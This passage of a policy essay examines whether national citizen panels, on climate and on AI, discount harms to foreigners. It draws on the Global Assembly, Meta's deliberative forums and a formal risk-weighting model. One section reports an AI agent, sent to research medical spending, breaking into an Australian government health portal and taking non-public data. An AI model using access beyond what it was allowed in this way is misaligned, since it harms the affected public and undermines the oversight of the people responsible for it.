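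A climate assembly with a national remit can still adopt a global goal. In 2021 a German assembly organised by civil-society groups considered how to make climate policy that was "good for us, good for our environment and good for our country". Its members nevertheless gave top priority to limiting global warming to 1.5°C, a goal that can only be defined for the whole world. Germans would also benefit from that limit, so the choice doesn't show how much weight members gave to people in other countries.

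### A question about humanity

Scotland's climate assembly and the Global Assembly were given almost the same question. Members in Scotland were asked how Scotland should change, while Global Assembly members were asked what humanity can do, and both groups were asked for a fair and effective answer. Because the two assemblies also had different members, briefings and speakers, comparing their reports doesn't directly show how much a national remit narrows people's attention.

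An earlier project, World Wide Views, came closer to changing only the question. It involved 10,000 people in 76 countries before the UN's 2015 climate summit in Paris. As Conway-Lamb and colleagues point out, they met in separate national debates and for only one day. A longer version would be a useful test because participants would be talking to compatriots, as in Scotland, but about a global problem. Half of the national panels could receive a national question instead.

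Members of the Global Assembly also came from particular places but represented only themselves. A member of the reactor panel might give representing their country as one reason for discounting deaths abroad, but no one in the Global Assembly had that role. *The Global Climate Assembly* argues that an elected global parliament would find it hard to avoid competition between national interests, and notes that the political theorist John Dryzek and others have proposed assemblies chosen by lottery to avoid many such problems.

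### How the organisers found 100 people

In July 2021 a computer picked 100 points on the world map for the Global Assembly. Densely populated places were more likely to be picked, with a cap on very populous countries. Eighteen points fell in China, 18 in India and five in the United States, while Britain, France and Germany had one each. According to *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, an evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), a local organisation near each point, called a community host, then recruited four to six people, which produced a pool of 675. A second lottery chose one person for each point so that the group resembled the world's population in age, gender, education and opinion on climate change. About a third of those chosen had never been to school or had left before they were 12, and 32% did not think that climate change was a global crisis.

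Some hosts could not recruit at random. The pandemic ruled out knocking on doors in many places, and one host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between host and recruit, but some members were their host's friends or colleagues. People who know someone in a civil-society organisation may be more concerned about distant harm than their neighbours are, although the organisers balanced the group on climate opinion.

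Even a perfect lottery would have left out many of the people with the most to lose. With 100 places for almost 8 billion people, an island nation of 100,000 has about a 1 in 800 chance of sending anyone. None of the points drawn in the lottery fell in Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands. Giving every person an equal chance fits the idea that everyone's interests count equally, but people who may lose their whole country have far more at stake than most. Curato and colleagues suggest that future organisers consider favouring the people most affected by climate change.

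The assembly met online for 68 hours between 7 October and 18 December 2021. Members worked mostly in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator and a notetaker, and many spoke through interpreters. They read a booklet, watched recorded talks by experts and drafted a *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth*. Members presented it on 1 November at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the speakers at the presentation included Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, whose country's assembly had reported that summer. Members then followed the conference online, revised the declaration and approved the final version by majority vote in December.

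This time, witnesses from badly affected countries did speak. Vaine Wichman, of the Cook Islands National Council of Women, described what climate change was doing to women's livelihoods. Saleemul Huq, who directed a climate research centre in Bangladesh, and Faustin Vinungoma, an activist with a Rwandan network, also gave recorded testimony, but only on 20 November, after members had approved the first version of the declaration.

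### What the declaration asked of rich countries

The declaration called on the largest emitters to lead in fighting climate change and on industrialised countries to support developing countries' climate measures. It also proposed carbon taxes, financial support for clean energy instead of fossil fuels, and adding a right to a clean environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Like the French convention, the assembly wanted to make ecocide a crime. *Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021), a summary published on the day of the Glasgow presentation, also quotes the assembly's complaint that powerful countries and large corporations have "a disproportionate influence" on climate decisions.

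These demands go well beyond anything in the four national reports. They are weak evidence about w, though, because only 14 of the 100 points were in countries that the World Bank then classed as high-income. Even if all 14 members from those countries had voted against helping developing countries, the other 86 could easily have passed the proposal. Many of the 86 would have been requesting help for their own compatriots, which someone whose w is 0 would support.

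We would therefore learn most from the votes of the 14, but the published evaluation identifies the people it quotes only by region. One member from North America said that the wealthiest countries bore the greatest responsibility for addressing the crisis. Others from Asia and from Latin America and the Caribbean criticised rich countries' lifestyles and the governments that let foreign companies damage the environment. The one remark from North America is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the speaker held that view before the assembly began.

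Members also chose the most ambitious pathway for cutting emissions. Curato and colleagues found this unsurprising, since the groups had not discussed the trade-offs in any depth. They saw the same lack of scrutiny in the discussion of ecocide. Members justified making it a crime by appealing to principles such as fairness, which few people would reject, and did not look closely at whether the law would work or what it would involve. In the example of the $100 tonne, a citizen who forgets about the $100 will approve the cut whatever her w is, because $2 is more than zero.

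The assembly spent surprisingly little time on adaptation, measures such as sea walls or drought-resistant crops that help people live with a warmer climate. Many members came from countries that badly need it, and most of those interviewed had experienced severe effects of climate change themselves. Curato and colleagues think the experts' framing may explain several gaps in the discussion. A committee of nine experts, which advised on the briefing and the speakers, concentrated on cutting emissions and on what governments could do in the next five years. The topics that the committee gave little attention also received little attention in the groups.

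If people can neglect a subject because the briefing neglects it, even when their own homes or harvests may depend on it, then a national assembly in Scotland or Austria saying nothing about Bangladesh is poor evidence that its members didn't care about the country.

### Whether members from different regions influenced one another

As at Europolis, members of the Global Assembly could object when someone from another country proposed a policy that would hurt them. But a global assembly has an advantage over a national one only if its members listen to each other.

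Members of the Global Assembly seem, for the most part, to have exchanged few reasons with one another. Many told interviewers that the assembly had felt like a classroom, with the facilitators as teachers and the other members as classmates. A member from Central Africa would have accepted correction only from the experts and the group's facilitator, not from fellow members. One facilitator felt that when people were asked for their own opinions, they repeated the booklet in other words. The evaluators did observe some real disagreement, for instance about how fast to phase out coal.

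Politeness was part of the problem. One member from Southeast Asia wanted to talk about a Chinese-owned coal plant on the island where they lived, but said nothing for fear of offending a Chinese member of the group. This is very nearly the reactor case, because a person living with harm from a foreign-owned plant was in the same conversation as a citizen of the owner's country.

In the Finnish experiment in Turku, by contrast, critics of immigration seemed to move further towards accepting it when an immigrant sat in their group. The Finns were discussing immigration itself, so nobody had to bring up the subject with an awkward complaint. They also spoke without interpreters. If these differences explain the result, organisers who bring in people from harmed countries should ask them directly about the harm, so that describing it doesn't look like an accusation.

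Members paid most attention to each other when they stopped arguing. In one session, some showed videos, a few with music and dance, of how the climate and ecological crisis had affected their lives. Curato and colleagues report that the videos had a powerful effect on the small groups. Two interviewees remembered a participant who joined from outside a precarious-looking home in what seemed to be hot wind, and said that others had felt sympathy. Such sympathy could raise a person's w, but it might also pass quickly, and no one measured whether it changed what members were willing to give up.

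The evaluation's interviews, held some months after the event, were mainly with members from disadvantaged backgrounds. They therefore revealed less about the reactions of better-off members, whose regard for foreigners is most in question here. Nicole Curato, the lead author, had also chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees. However, the report is hardly flattering to the assembly, and direct observation and transcripts support what the interviewees said about the lack of argument.

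### The successor linked to COP30

Organisers initially planned a second global assembly on a larger scale. Mehr Demokratie's *Global Citizens' Assembly for People and Planet* describes a launch in New York at which they announced a core group of 300 people and a coalition of about 40 organisations. Brazil, the host of the 2025 climate conference COP30, was to give the assembly a central place there. On 20 November 2025 the Brazilian presidency launched a "Citizens' Track", which PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) presented as the first direct, formal role for ordinary citizens at UN climate summits.

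The assembly met after the conference and had 105 members. Its organisers changed the lottery in ways that answer some of the criticisms of the 2021 assembly. Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* explains that they capped the number of members from each country and UN region, required members from at least 60 countries, and allowed slightly more places for people in the countries most vulnerable to climate change. The algorithm still used population data to give everyone on Earth a nearly equal chance of selection within those limits.

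The members held 14 three-hour online sessions from 17 January to 14 March 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. They worked in groups based on time zones, which is practical but affects who can influence whom. Europeans probably met Africans often and people from East Asia or the Pacific much less.

Their question included foreigners because it asked how "everyone" could have enough food. The organisers also built trade-offs into the procedure, after these had been a weak point in 2021. In the last of three stages, members compared approaches by asking who would benefit, who would lose and how to reduce the harm (Global Citizens' Assembly, *Global assemblies*). A national panel on the reactor could use the same questions, provided that it counted people in other countries among those who would lose.

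The members agreed on 22 calls to action. One would require at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practice instead of volume. Another would protect forests while phasing down industrial animal farming. Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) reports that every call received at least 85% support. Its writer, Rich Wilson, works for the Iswe Foundation, one of the organisations behind the assembly.

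An 85% majority does not necessarily include people from both rich and poor countries. If all 105 members voted, 90 votes were enough, which leaves 15 people who may not have agreed. Rich countries would have had about 15 members if they had held the same share of places as in 2021, though the new quotas may have given them more. It is very unlikely that all of them opposed every call, but only a breakdown of the votes by country could rule out a split between rich and poor.

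Wilson reports that support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming together rose by 29 percentage points during the assembly, including among people from livestock-farming communities. Those members moved towards a policy that could cost their neighbours money and would help people far away, as one would expect if w had risen. They may instead have learned how much deforestation livestock farming causes, just as participants in Philadelphia learned how little their government spent on aid. Wilson writes that "nobody engineered" the shift, but to show that, the organisers would need a comparison with people who had read different materials or had not taken part.

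It is not yet clear what governments will do with the calls. The organisers presented them to policymakers and journalists during London Climate Action Week in June 2026, and Wilson says they are meant to feed into the UN climate process with the backing of a coalition that includes Brazil. The first assembly had no such backing from the conference hosts, and early studies concluded that it had limited influence on climate negotiations.

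## What citizen panels on AI have said about people abroad

An AI system built in one country can put people out of work, deceive them or endanger them in many others. But organisers of citizen panels on AI have mostly asked narrower questions than the Global Assembly did, about how AI should treat users, patients and employees.

### A Swiss assembly that chose its own subjects

In November 2025, the AI Center of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days over two weekends. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that members heard from experts, identified eight clusters of issues, narrowed them to five and drafted 20 proposals.

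Members picked the issues themselves, so their omissions were less a result of the remit than those of the French and British climate assemblies. They could have discussed the workers in poor countries who label data for AI companies, or how an AI failure would affect people abroad, but they chose the role of the Swiss state, education, jobs, labels for human-made work, and responsible use. Among other things, they wanted a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a task force against cybercrime.

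Other countries appear in only a few phrases. Members asked for more "national and international research", for copyright protection under both national and international law, and for support for spreading a Swiss label for human-made work at home and abroad. All of these would help Swiss researchers and artists, so a member who gives no weight to people abroad (w = 0) could have voted for them.

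Members also wanted the federal office to respect human rights and "Swiss values", which they said included humanitarianism, peace and diplomacy. This is close to what Forst calls communitarian deliberation, since members were asking what their own country stands for. A later Swiss panel could cite humanitarianism as a reason not to endanger people in other countries, but this assembly did not connect it to any policy that would require Switzerland to give something up.

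The setting was also more domestic than the open agenda suggests. The speakers named in the report were an EPFL professor, two members of the Swiss parliament and a representative of CH++, a Swiss organisation. Members knew they were writing for Swiss authorities, among others. Their silence about people abroad is therefore weak evidence of a low w.

The organisers recruited the assembly's members from 734 residents who had answered a survey. When asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 31% of respondents named the Swiss government, 8% the European Union and 7% international organisations, while 27% did not know. Someone may name the national government only because it can pass and enforce laws, and still want those laws to protect foreigners.

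The survey also found that 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, and the published shares imply that about 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. The assembly did not make dangerous AI one of its five issues, though its preamble calls for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own. An uncontrollable AI system would threaten Switzerland too, so people can worry about it without thinking of anyone abroad.

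### Panels on consumer law, health and democracy

Other recent panels were given topics that left even less room for people abroad. In October 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for instance in hiring, healthcare and housing. Such a law protects people in Colorado, so participants had little reason to mention people in other countries.

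The same applies to an Irish jury of 24 people who met between September and December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. A platform of patient organisations, scientists and industry organised the jury. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), the jury made 25 recommendations, based on the belief that AI should always work alongside humans.

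The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that a panel of about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU states met three times over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic resilience. The panel's many topics included AI and "technological sovereignty", which usually means depending less on foreign suppliers. When a panel discusses AI in terms of sovereignty, people outside the EU come up as competitors or as a source of risk to Europeans. The recommendations fall under political participation, transparent institutions, reliable information and social cohesion, all of which concern life inside the EU.

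### Meta's forums

Meta, which owns Facebook, has commissioned a series of deliberative polls, which it calls community forums, from the Stanford lab. They are useful here because the organisers asked people in several countries the same questions. The table uses the dates, samples and questions from Meta's website. The 2023 sample size comes from *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, by Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), and the 2022 figures come from a separate Meta page.

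| Date | Countries | Participants | Question (shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 32 countries | 6,488 | How far should platform owners protect people from bullying and harassment in virtual reality? |
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | What principles should guide how generative AI engages with users? |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How should AI agents personalise what they do, and how should they and users interact? |
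| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | How should people use AI agents, and where do they see the most value? |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 550 | How do expectations of privacy change as wearable devices spread, and who should decide the rules? |

Five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, joined Meta in sponsoring the 2025 forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

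People from different countries did not meet in the 2023 and 2024 forums. Chang and colleagues say their forum was four independent deliberations, and Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* says participants in 2024 also deliberated separately by country. The forums therefore allow comparisons between publics discussing the same proposals, but they cannot show whether talking to people from other countries changes how participants regard them.

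The 2022 forum was about virtual reality rather than AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®* reports that 75% of participants said they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves, but those people may not have been in other countries. Participants spoke 23 languages, so many of them probably talked mainly to people who shared their language, and a person "very different from me" may live in the same city.

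### Global and national sources of information

At the 2023 forum, held over one weekend, participants chose between global and national authorities in some of the proposals. The table gives the share who approved of each proposal before and after deliberation. Chang and colleagues also surveyed a control group of 1,108 people, but the table does not subtract the control group's changes from the participants' changes.

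| Chatbots should use | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globally recognised sources, such as the World Health Organization | 78% → 77% | 81% → 84% | 78% → 83% | 62% → 65% |
| Sources from the user's national organisations | 67% → 69% | 42% → 51% | 54% → 61% | 48% → 59% |
| Perspectives from international organisations, even if they conflict with local or national ones | 70% → 62% | 65% → 63% | 47% → 55% | 52% → 55% |
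| Perspectives from the country that created the chatbot | 72% → 77% | 41% → 51% | 39% → 48% | 45% → 58% |

Global sources for chatbots were more popular than national ones in all four countries, both before and after deliberation. The gap narrowed in each country, most of all in the United States, where it shrank from 14 points to 6. This shift may not mean that participants cared less about people abroad, since the choice of sources affects a chatbot's accuracy more than it affects who bears a harm. A participant could, for example, have decided that a national health agency knows more about local vaccination rules.

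Support for perspectives from international organisations fell by about eight points in Brazil and rose by eight in Spain. The highest and lowest countries were 23 points apart before the weekend and 8 afterwards. The publics never met, but their views became more alike, perhaps because they had read the same arguments. However, Chang and colleagues mark the Brazilian change as statistically significant but not the Spanish one.

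The wording in the last row can mean different things in different countries. American companies made the best-known chatbots of 2023, so an American who wanted a chatbot to reflect the country that created it was probably choosing her own country's views. A Brazilian who gave the same answer may have been accepting foreign ones. Brazilians may be much more open to foreign views than Americans are, or they may have been imagining a chatbot made in Brazil.

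Human rights affected support more than geography did. After deliberation, only 30% of Germans and 39% of Americans wanted chatbots to draw perspectives from the user's national organisations regardless of their human-rights records. When the proposal excluded perspectives that violate fundamental rights or marginalise some groups, 70% of Germans and 62% of Americans supported it. The pattern was the same in Brazil and Spain.

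This is the closest any published result comes to concern for people in other countries. The proposal refers to "the user's" country, so it would apply to users everywhere. A German who supported the exception may have wanted to protect a minority in another country, but she may just as well have been thinking only of minorities in Germany.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants in the 2025 forum on AI agents supported agents that adapt to a user's culture, and preferred agents that ask about norms over ones that assume them. These results also leave it unclear whether participants were thinking of people abroad. An American might support such agents out of respect for Indian users, but an Indian might support them so that her own agent doesn't assume American norms.

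### Publics that expect different things from AI

After the 2023 forum, 82% of Brazilian participants thought AI has a positive impact, compared with 75% in Spain, 61% in Germany and 54% in the United States. Differences in turnout may explain part of the gap, since the share of invited people who took part ranged from 32% in Brazil to 44% in Spain. But turnout alone is unlikely to explain the 28-point difference between Brazil and the United States.

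Such differences could lead two national panels to vote in opposite ways even if neither cared less about foreigners than about its own citizens. An American vote to slow AI down might deny Brazilians benefits that most of them expect, and a Brazilian vote to speed it up might expose Americans to risks that many of them would refuse. To find out whether either panel would give people in the other country less weight, the organisers would have had to ask each panel about a harm to those people, but none of the questions that Meta lists is about such a harm.

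National averages also leave out many changes in individual opinion. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) compared participants in the 2022 and 2023 forums with their control groups. They ranked people from least to most supportive of each proposal and measured how much the ranking changed. The ranking stays the same if everyone moves up by one point, but changes if supporters and sceptics swap places. It changed more among participants than among the control groups, who answered the survey twice without deliberating, on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. Brazilian support for global sources barely moved, from 78% to 77%, but many Brazilians may have changed their minds in opposite directions. The same could be true when the average on a question about harm abroad doesn't change.

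Goyal and colleagues also analysed what 617 people said in a 2021 deliberation involving American colleges. Groups tended to move towards the position that their members had supported aloud, and the link was stronger when speakers gave examples and reasons. Points that nobody in the group had made before did not have a similar effect. The study can't prove that the arguments caused the shifts. If they did, the forty deaths on page 60 of the reactor booklet may have little influence on a panel until a member uses them in an argument, and on a national panel that member will be from the same country as everyone else.

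### No vote on a catastrophe

None of these panels was asked to accept or refuse a catastrophic risk from AI, and the organisers do not report telling members how harm from AI would fall on different countries. The results therefore give no value for w, and no panel's approval of AI amounts to consent to endanger people abroad.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk a society is prepared to bear, and cites the French climate convention as an example. The argument is strongest when the society that decides also bears the risk. The French convention doesn't fit that condition well, because most of the harm from French emissions falls outside France.

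The existing panels suggest that a national panel could go wrong without caring less about foreigners, because members often come to like AI more. The Swiss participants reported a more favourable view at the end. In Meta's 2023 forum, the share who saw a positive impact rose by four to nine points in each country. A controlled study by Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, summarised in *Science and Technology* from the Stanford Center on Democracy, Development, and the Rule of Law, found that people became more supportive of using AI in decision processes after learning about specific uses.

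They may have had good reasons. But suppose that the reactor panel's briefing persuades members that cleaner air will save twenty compatriots instead of ten. The condition for approval becomes

20 > 2 + 40w, which holds when w < 0.45.

A member whose w is 0.4 would have rejected the reactor before but now approves it, although she cares about the people downwind as much as she did then. A briefing on AI that details benefits at home and leaves out harm abroad would have the same effect.

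Two proposals would give people in other countries a voice. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of national governments and AI laboratories. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the French organisation Missions Publiques and the Stanford lab launched a coalition that wants the debate to include everyone whom AI affects (Missions Publiques, *A Coalition for Inclusive AI*). According to Democracy Without Borders, the coalition plans local dialogues and a global deliberative poll, with 10,000 citizens from more than 100 countries.

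A poll on that scale could also test whether people are more willing to accept a risk when most of the victims would be foreigners, which the earlier panels did not measure. The organisers could describe the same AI accident to everyone, but tell a random half of each national sample that most of the victims would be compatriots and the other half that most would be foreigners. They could then compare how many people in each half accept the risk.

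## How a national panel would weigh an AI catastrophe that falls mainly abroad

Suppose a government asks a panel of its citizens whether a company may release a powerful new AI system. The system will speed up medical research and save lives at home, but it could also cause a disaster that kills mostly people in other countries. The panel faces the same kind of choice as it would with a nuclear reactor on the border, except that the accident would be much larger and much less likely.

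### The decision rule

Let B be the number of lives the system will save at home, p the probability of the catastrophe, D the deaths at home if it happens, and F the deaths abroad. A citizen who considers only lives approves the release when

B > p(D + wF).

In a hypothetical case, an AI system will save 3,000 people at home (B), and the catastrophe would kill 1 million people at home (D) and 9 million abroad (F). If a panel member gives each foreign death a weight of w relative to a domestic death, the highest probability of catastrophe that member will accept is B / (D + wF).

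| Foreign weight (w) | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | about 0.055% |
| 0.1 | about 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.3% |

A member who ignores foreigners will accept ten times as much risk as one who counts them equally. If the experts put the probability at 0.1%, the expected deaths are 1,000 at home and 9,000 abroad, and the condition for approval becomes

3,000 > 1,000 + 9,000w, which holds when w < 0.22.

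The discount changes a member's verdict only when B lies between pD and p(D + F), here between 1,000 and 10,000 lives. If the system saved only 500 people, even a member with a w of 0 would refuse it, because the expected deaths in her own country would exceed 500. If it saved 12,000, even a member with a w of 1 would approve it, unless she also believed in a strict duty not to harm.

A catastrophe that also kills most people at home is usually outside this range. Suppose it would kill 40 million of the country's 50 million people. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected loss at home alone is 40,000 lives, so even someone who cares nothing for foreigners refuses. She would accept the risk only if the probability were below 0.0075%. Suppose it is 0.005%, and 5 billion people would die abroad. The expected deaths are then 2,000 at home and 250,000 abroad. She approves, but anyone with a w above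 0.004 refuses, so the panel must give people abroad some weight to protect them, but very little is enough.

The rule also leaves out benefits abroad. If the system would save G people in other countries, a member approves when

B + wG > p(D + wF).

If the release saves 5,000 lives abroad and the probability stays at 0.1%, anyone with a w below 0.5 accepts it, instead of only those below 0.22. If it saves more than 7,000, even a member with a w of 1 approves. A company that wants a licence therefore has a strong reason to bring up G. However, the foreigners who gain may not be the ones who die, and a member who follows Miller or Pogge will not accept that a cure in one country makes up for deaths in another.

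Treating a 0.1% chance of 10 million deaths as equal to 10,000 certain deaths is disputable. Some members will want to pay extra to avoid a single enormous disaster, while others will barely distinguish between 1 million deaths and 10 million, like respondents in the surveys about Iran.

The larger difficulty is knowing the probability. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the failure rates of valves and pumps, but nobody has comparable records for an AI catastrophe. Suppose one expert tells the panel the chance is 0.01% and another says 1%. Members who believe the first should approve even at w = 1, and members who believe the second should refuse even at w = 0. The two estimates differ by a factor of 100, while raising w from 0 to 1 changes the acceptable probability by only a factor of ten. A panel that cares a great deal about foreigners could therefore still make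 a very bad decision for them by misjudging the probability.

### Which AI dangers would fall mainly on foreigners

For any one country, even a catastrophe that strikes everywhere equally falls mainly abroad. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so for every American who died, more than twenty foreigners would die. For a small country, the ratio is in the hundreds or thousands.

Some dangers, plausibly including cyberattacks, could also spare the country that builds the system. The Australian government's Protective Security Policy Framework *Policy Advisory* warns that frontier AI (the most advanced models) makes known vulnerabilities, old computer systems and weak security habits more dangerous. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected vulnerability and now take about ten hours, according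 to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is right, a country with enough specialists to repair its systems overnight has a large advantage over one that needs months.

The advisory is for Australian agencies and does not compare countries, so it is an inference that older systems would make people in poorer countries the likelier victims. Rich countries could instead be hit harder, because their hospitals, banks and power grids run on networked computers and they have more to lose than a country where clinics keep paper records.

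An engineered disease would cross every border, but a country with vaccine factories and spare hospital beds should lose a smaller share of its people than one without them. If AI helped somebody make such a disease, the country that had licensed the AI might therefore suffer less than most, though the outbreak could equally begin there. Military AI is different because the people who deploy it intend to harm foreigners. A panel judging such a weapon would bring in the feelings about enemies and blame that complicated the Iran surveys.

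There is no obvious reason why an AI system that nobody could control or switch off would spare its makers' country. If it killed most people everywhere, w would matter only at very low probabilities, as in the example of the 40 million. Smaller failures of control can affect any place with an internet connection, and one of them affected Australia.

### An American agent on an Australian website

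Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent run by the American company OpenAI broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. A minister later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events. The agent was an internal one without the safeguards typical of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

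OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after looking back over billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the Australian agency's address for security tips from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the information the agent obtained as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The portal was the kind of outdated system that the Australian security advice warns about. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and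 criticised the company for taking so long to notify his government. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that by 29 September OpenAI had apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its agencies. It plans independent tests of AI models, compulsory reporting of incidents and a regulator that can penalise AI companies. The review also suggested a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Until then, companies can largely decide for themselves whether to tell Australia about a breach like OpenAI's. OpenAI and Anthropic,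 another American developer, acknowledged this to the Australian parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The Australian police had not opened a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, HeadTopics reports.

In the decision rule, a breach like this has a D of roughly zero for the United States, and Australians bear all of F. An American panel asked "How should AI companies protect American users?" would have had no reason to consider it. No Australian had a say in whether OpenAI should run the agent, and for almost twelve weeks no Australian official knew what it had done.

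The delay is weak evidence of how much anyone at OpenAI cares about Australians, since the company had not noticed the breach for most of that time. Detecting a discount would require comparing this delay with how long the company takes to warn American agencies about similar incidents.

Goodin's comparison of states to lifeguards assumes that a state can see the dangers its people face. Australia could at least react once it knew, because it has a working parliament, its own security agencies and a market that AI companies want. OpenAI is helping to build a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A poor country without these advantages would have had much less influence over the company, and its people would have depended more on what Americans decided.

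### Why an AI panel might give foreigners little weight

The four reasons from the reactor example could also apply to a panel on AI. Its members may not know about the harm abroad, may care less about it, may think weighing it is not their job, or may hear nobody speak for the victims.

Ignorance is more likely here than in the reactor case, where wind maps show where fallout would go. An expert on AI may be unable to say whether deaths would occur in Lagos or Lyon. If the briefing leaves out what the experts can't estimate, members who would have counted foreigners fully leave F out of their calculation. They then compare 3,000 lives saved with 1,000 expected deaths at home and approve.

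The victims of a future catastrophe are also harder to picture than the people downwind, because there is no particular village next to the AI system whose residents could complain about it. The earlier panels on AI had no one whose job was to speak for such people, and mostly didn't discuss them.

Panel members may be more influenced by their role as national advisers when the subject is AI than when it is something else, because politicians so often discuss AI as a matter of national advantage. When Albanese announced the new rules after a foreign company's agent had broken into his government's website, he understandably said the aim was to shape AI "in Australia's interest". A panel that took that phrase as its remit would have no reason to ask what an Australian AI system might do to people in Indonesia.

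Many people describe AI as a race between states. This framing can change a vote in several ways, only some of which involve discounting harms to people abroad.

The first is through the probabilities. If a rival will build a similar system anyway, refusing does not bring the risk down to zero. Let q be the probability of the catastrophe if the panel's own country holds back. A member should then approve when

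B > (p − q)(D + wF).

If p is 0.1% and q is 0.08%, releasing the system adds 0.02 percentage points of risk, or 2,000 expected deaths in total. The release also saves 3,000 people, so even a member with a w of 1 would approve it. She would refuse if q were zero. A panel that is told "they will build it if we don't" may therefore approve the release without caring any less about foreigners.

The figure for q deserves at least as much scrutiny as the figure for p, because whoever supplies it can almost decide the vote. A rival might slow down if the first country did, or speed up because the first country had not slowed down. In the second case, releasing the system increases the risk from the rival as well as adding its own.

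In a race, members also have a new domestic benefit to count, not falling behind, and its size has no obvious limit. A race can also turn foreigners into opponents, like the Iranians in the war surveys. But most of the 9 million people who would die in the AI example may live in neither of the racing countries. A member who has come to think of "abroad" as the rival may never consider them. A facilitator could correct this by asking where the victims live.

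### Whose foreign weight decides the vote

The value of w differs among the members of a panel. Romano and colleagues found that favouritism varies far more between individuals than between nations, so any panel is likely to include members on both sides of the 0.22 threshold.

Suppose 100 members agree on all the figures and differ only in w, and are ranked from the lowest w to the highest. With a simple majority, approval needs 51 votes, so the release passes only if the 51st member approves. If approval needs 80 votes, the 80th member must approve.

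| Votes needed to approve | Member who decides | That member's w (invented) | Highest probability the panel accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 of 100 | 51st | 0.15 | about 0.13% |
| 80 of 100 | 80th | 0.6 | about 0.047% |

At a probability of 0.1%, the same people with the same opinions would approve the release under the first rule and refuse it under the second. Requiring a large majority for approval protects foreigners because the deciding vote then belongs to someone with a higher w.

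This holds only if the large majority is needed to *allow* the risk. Suppose instead that the company may go ahead unless 80 members vote to stop it. The 80 members with the highest w are the 21st in the line and everyone after, so the release goes ahead if the 21st member would approve it. The decision now depends on someone who cares less about foreigners than most of the panel does. A citizens' assembly that adopts recommendations only by a large majority works this way whenever it considers restricting something already legal.

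Discussion can also raise the panel's average w without changing the outcome. If ten members who already refuse the release go from 0.5 to 1, the average rises by 0.05 and the vote stays the same. If two members instead cross the threshold by going from 0.2 to 0.25, the average rises by only 0.001, but a 51–49 approval becomes a 49–51 refusal. Researchers studying how deliberation affects people abroad would therefore need to report both the average change and where members ended up relative to the threshold.

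One argument against high thresholds is that they favour whatever happens if the panel fails to agree, and refusing a medical AI system may also lead to deaths abroad. They also give more power to members who vote no for reasons unrelated to foreigners, such as a dislike of technology companies. When members disagree about the probability, their votes no longer depend on w alone. Someone with a w of 0.1 who thinks the risk is 0.3% expects losses equivalent to 5,700 compatriots' lives and refuses, while someone with a w of 1 who thinks it is 0.02% expects 2,000 and approves. A high threshold would then let the more worried member decide, and in this pair that member is the one who discounts foreigners.

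### How officials have valued damage abroad

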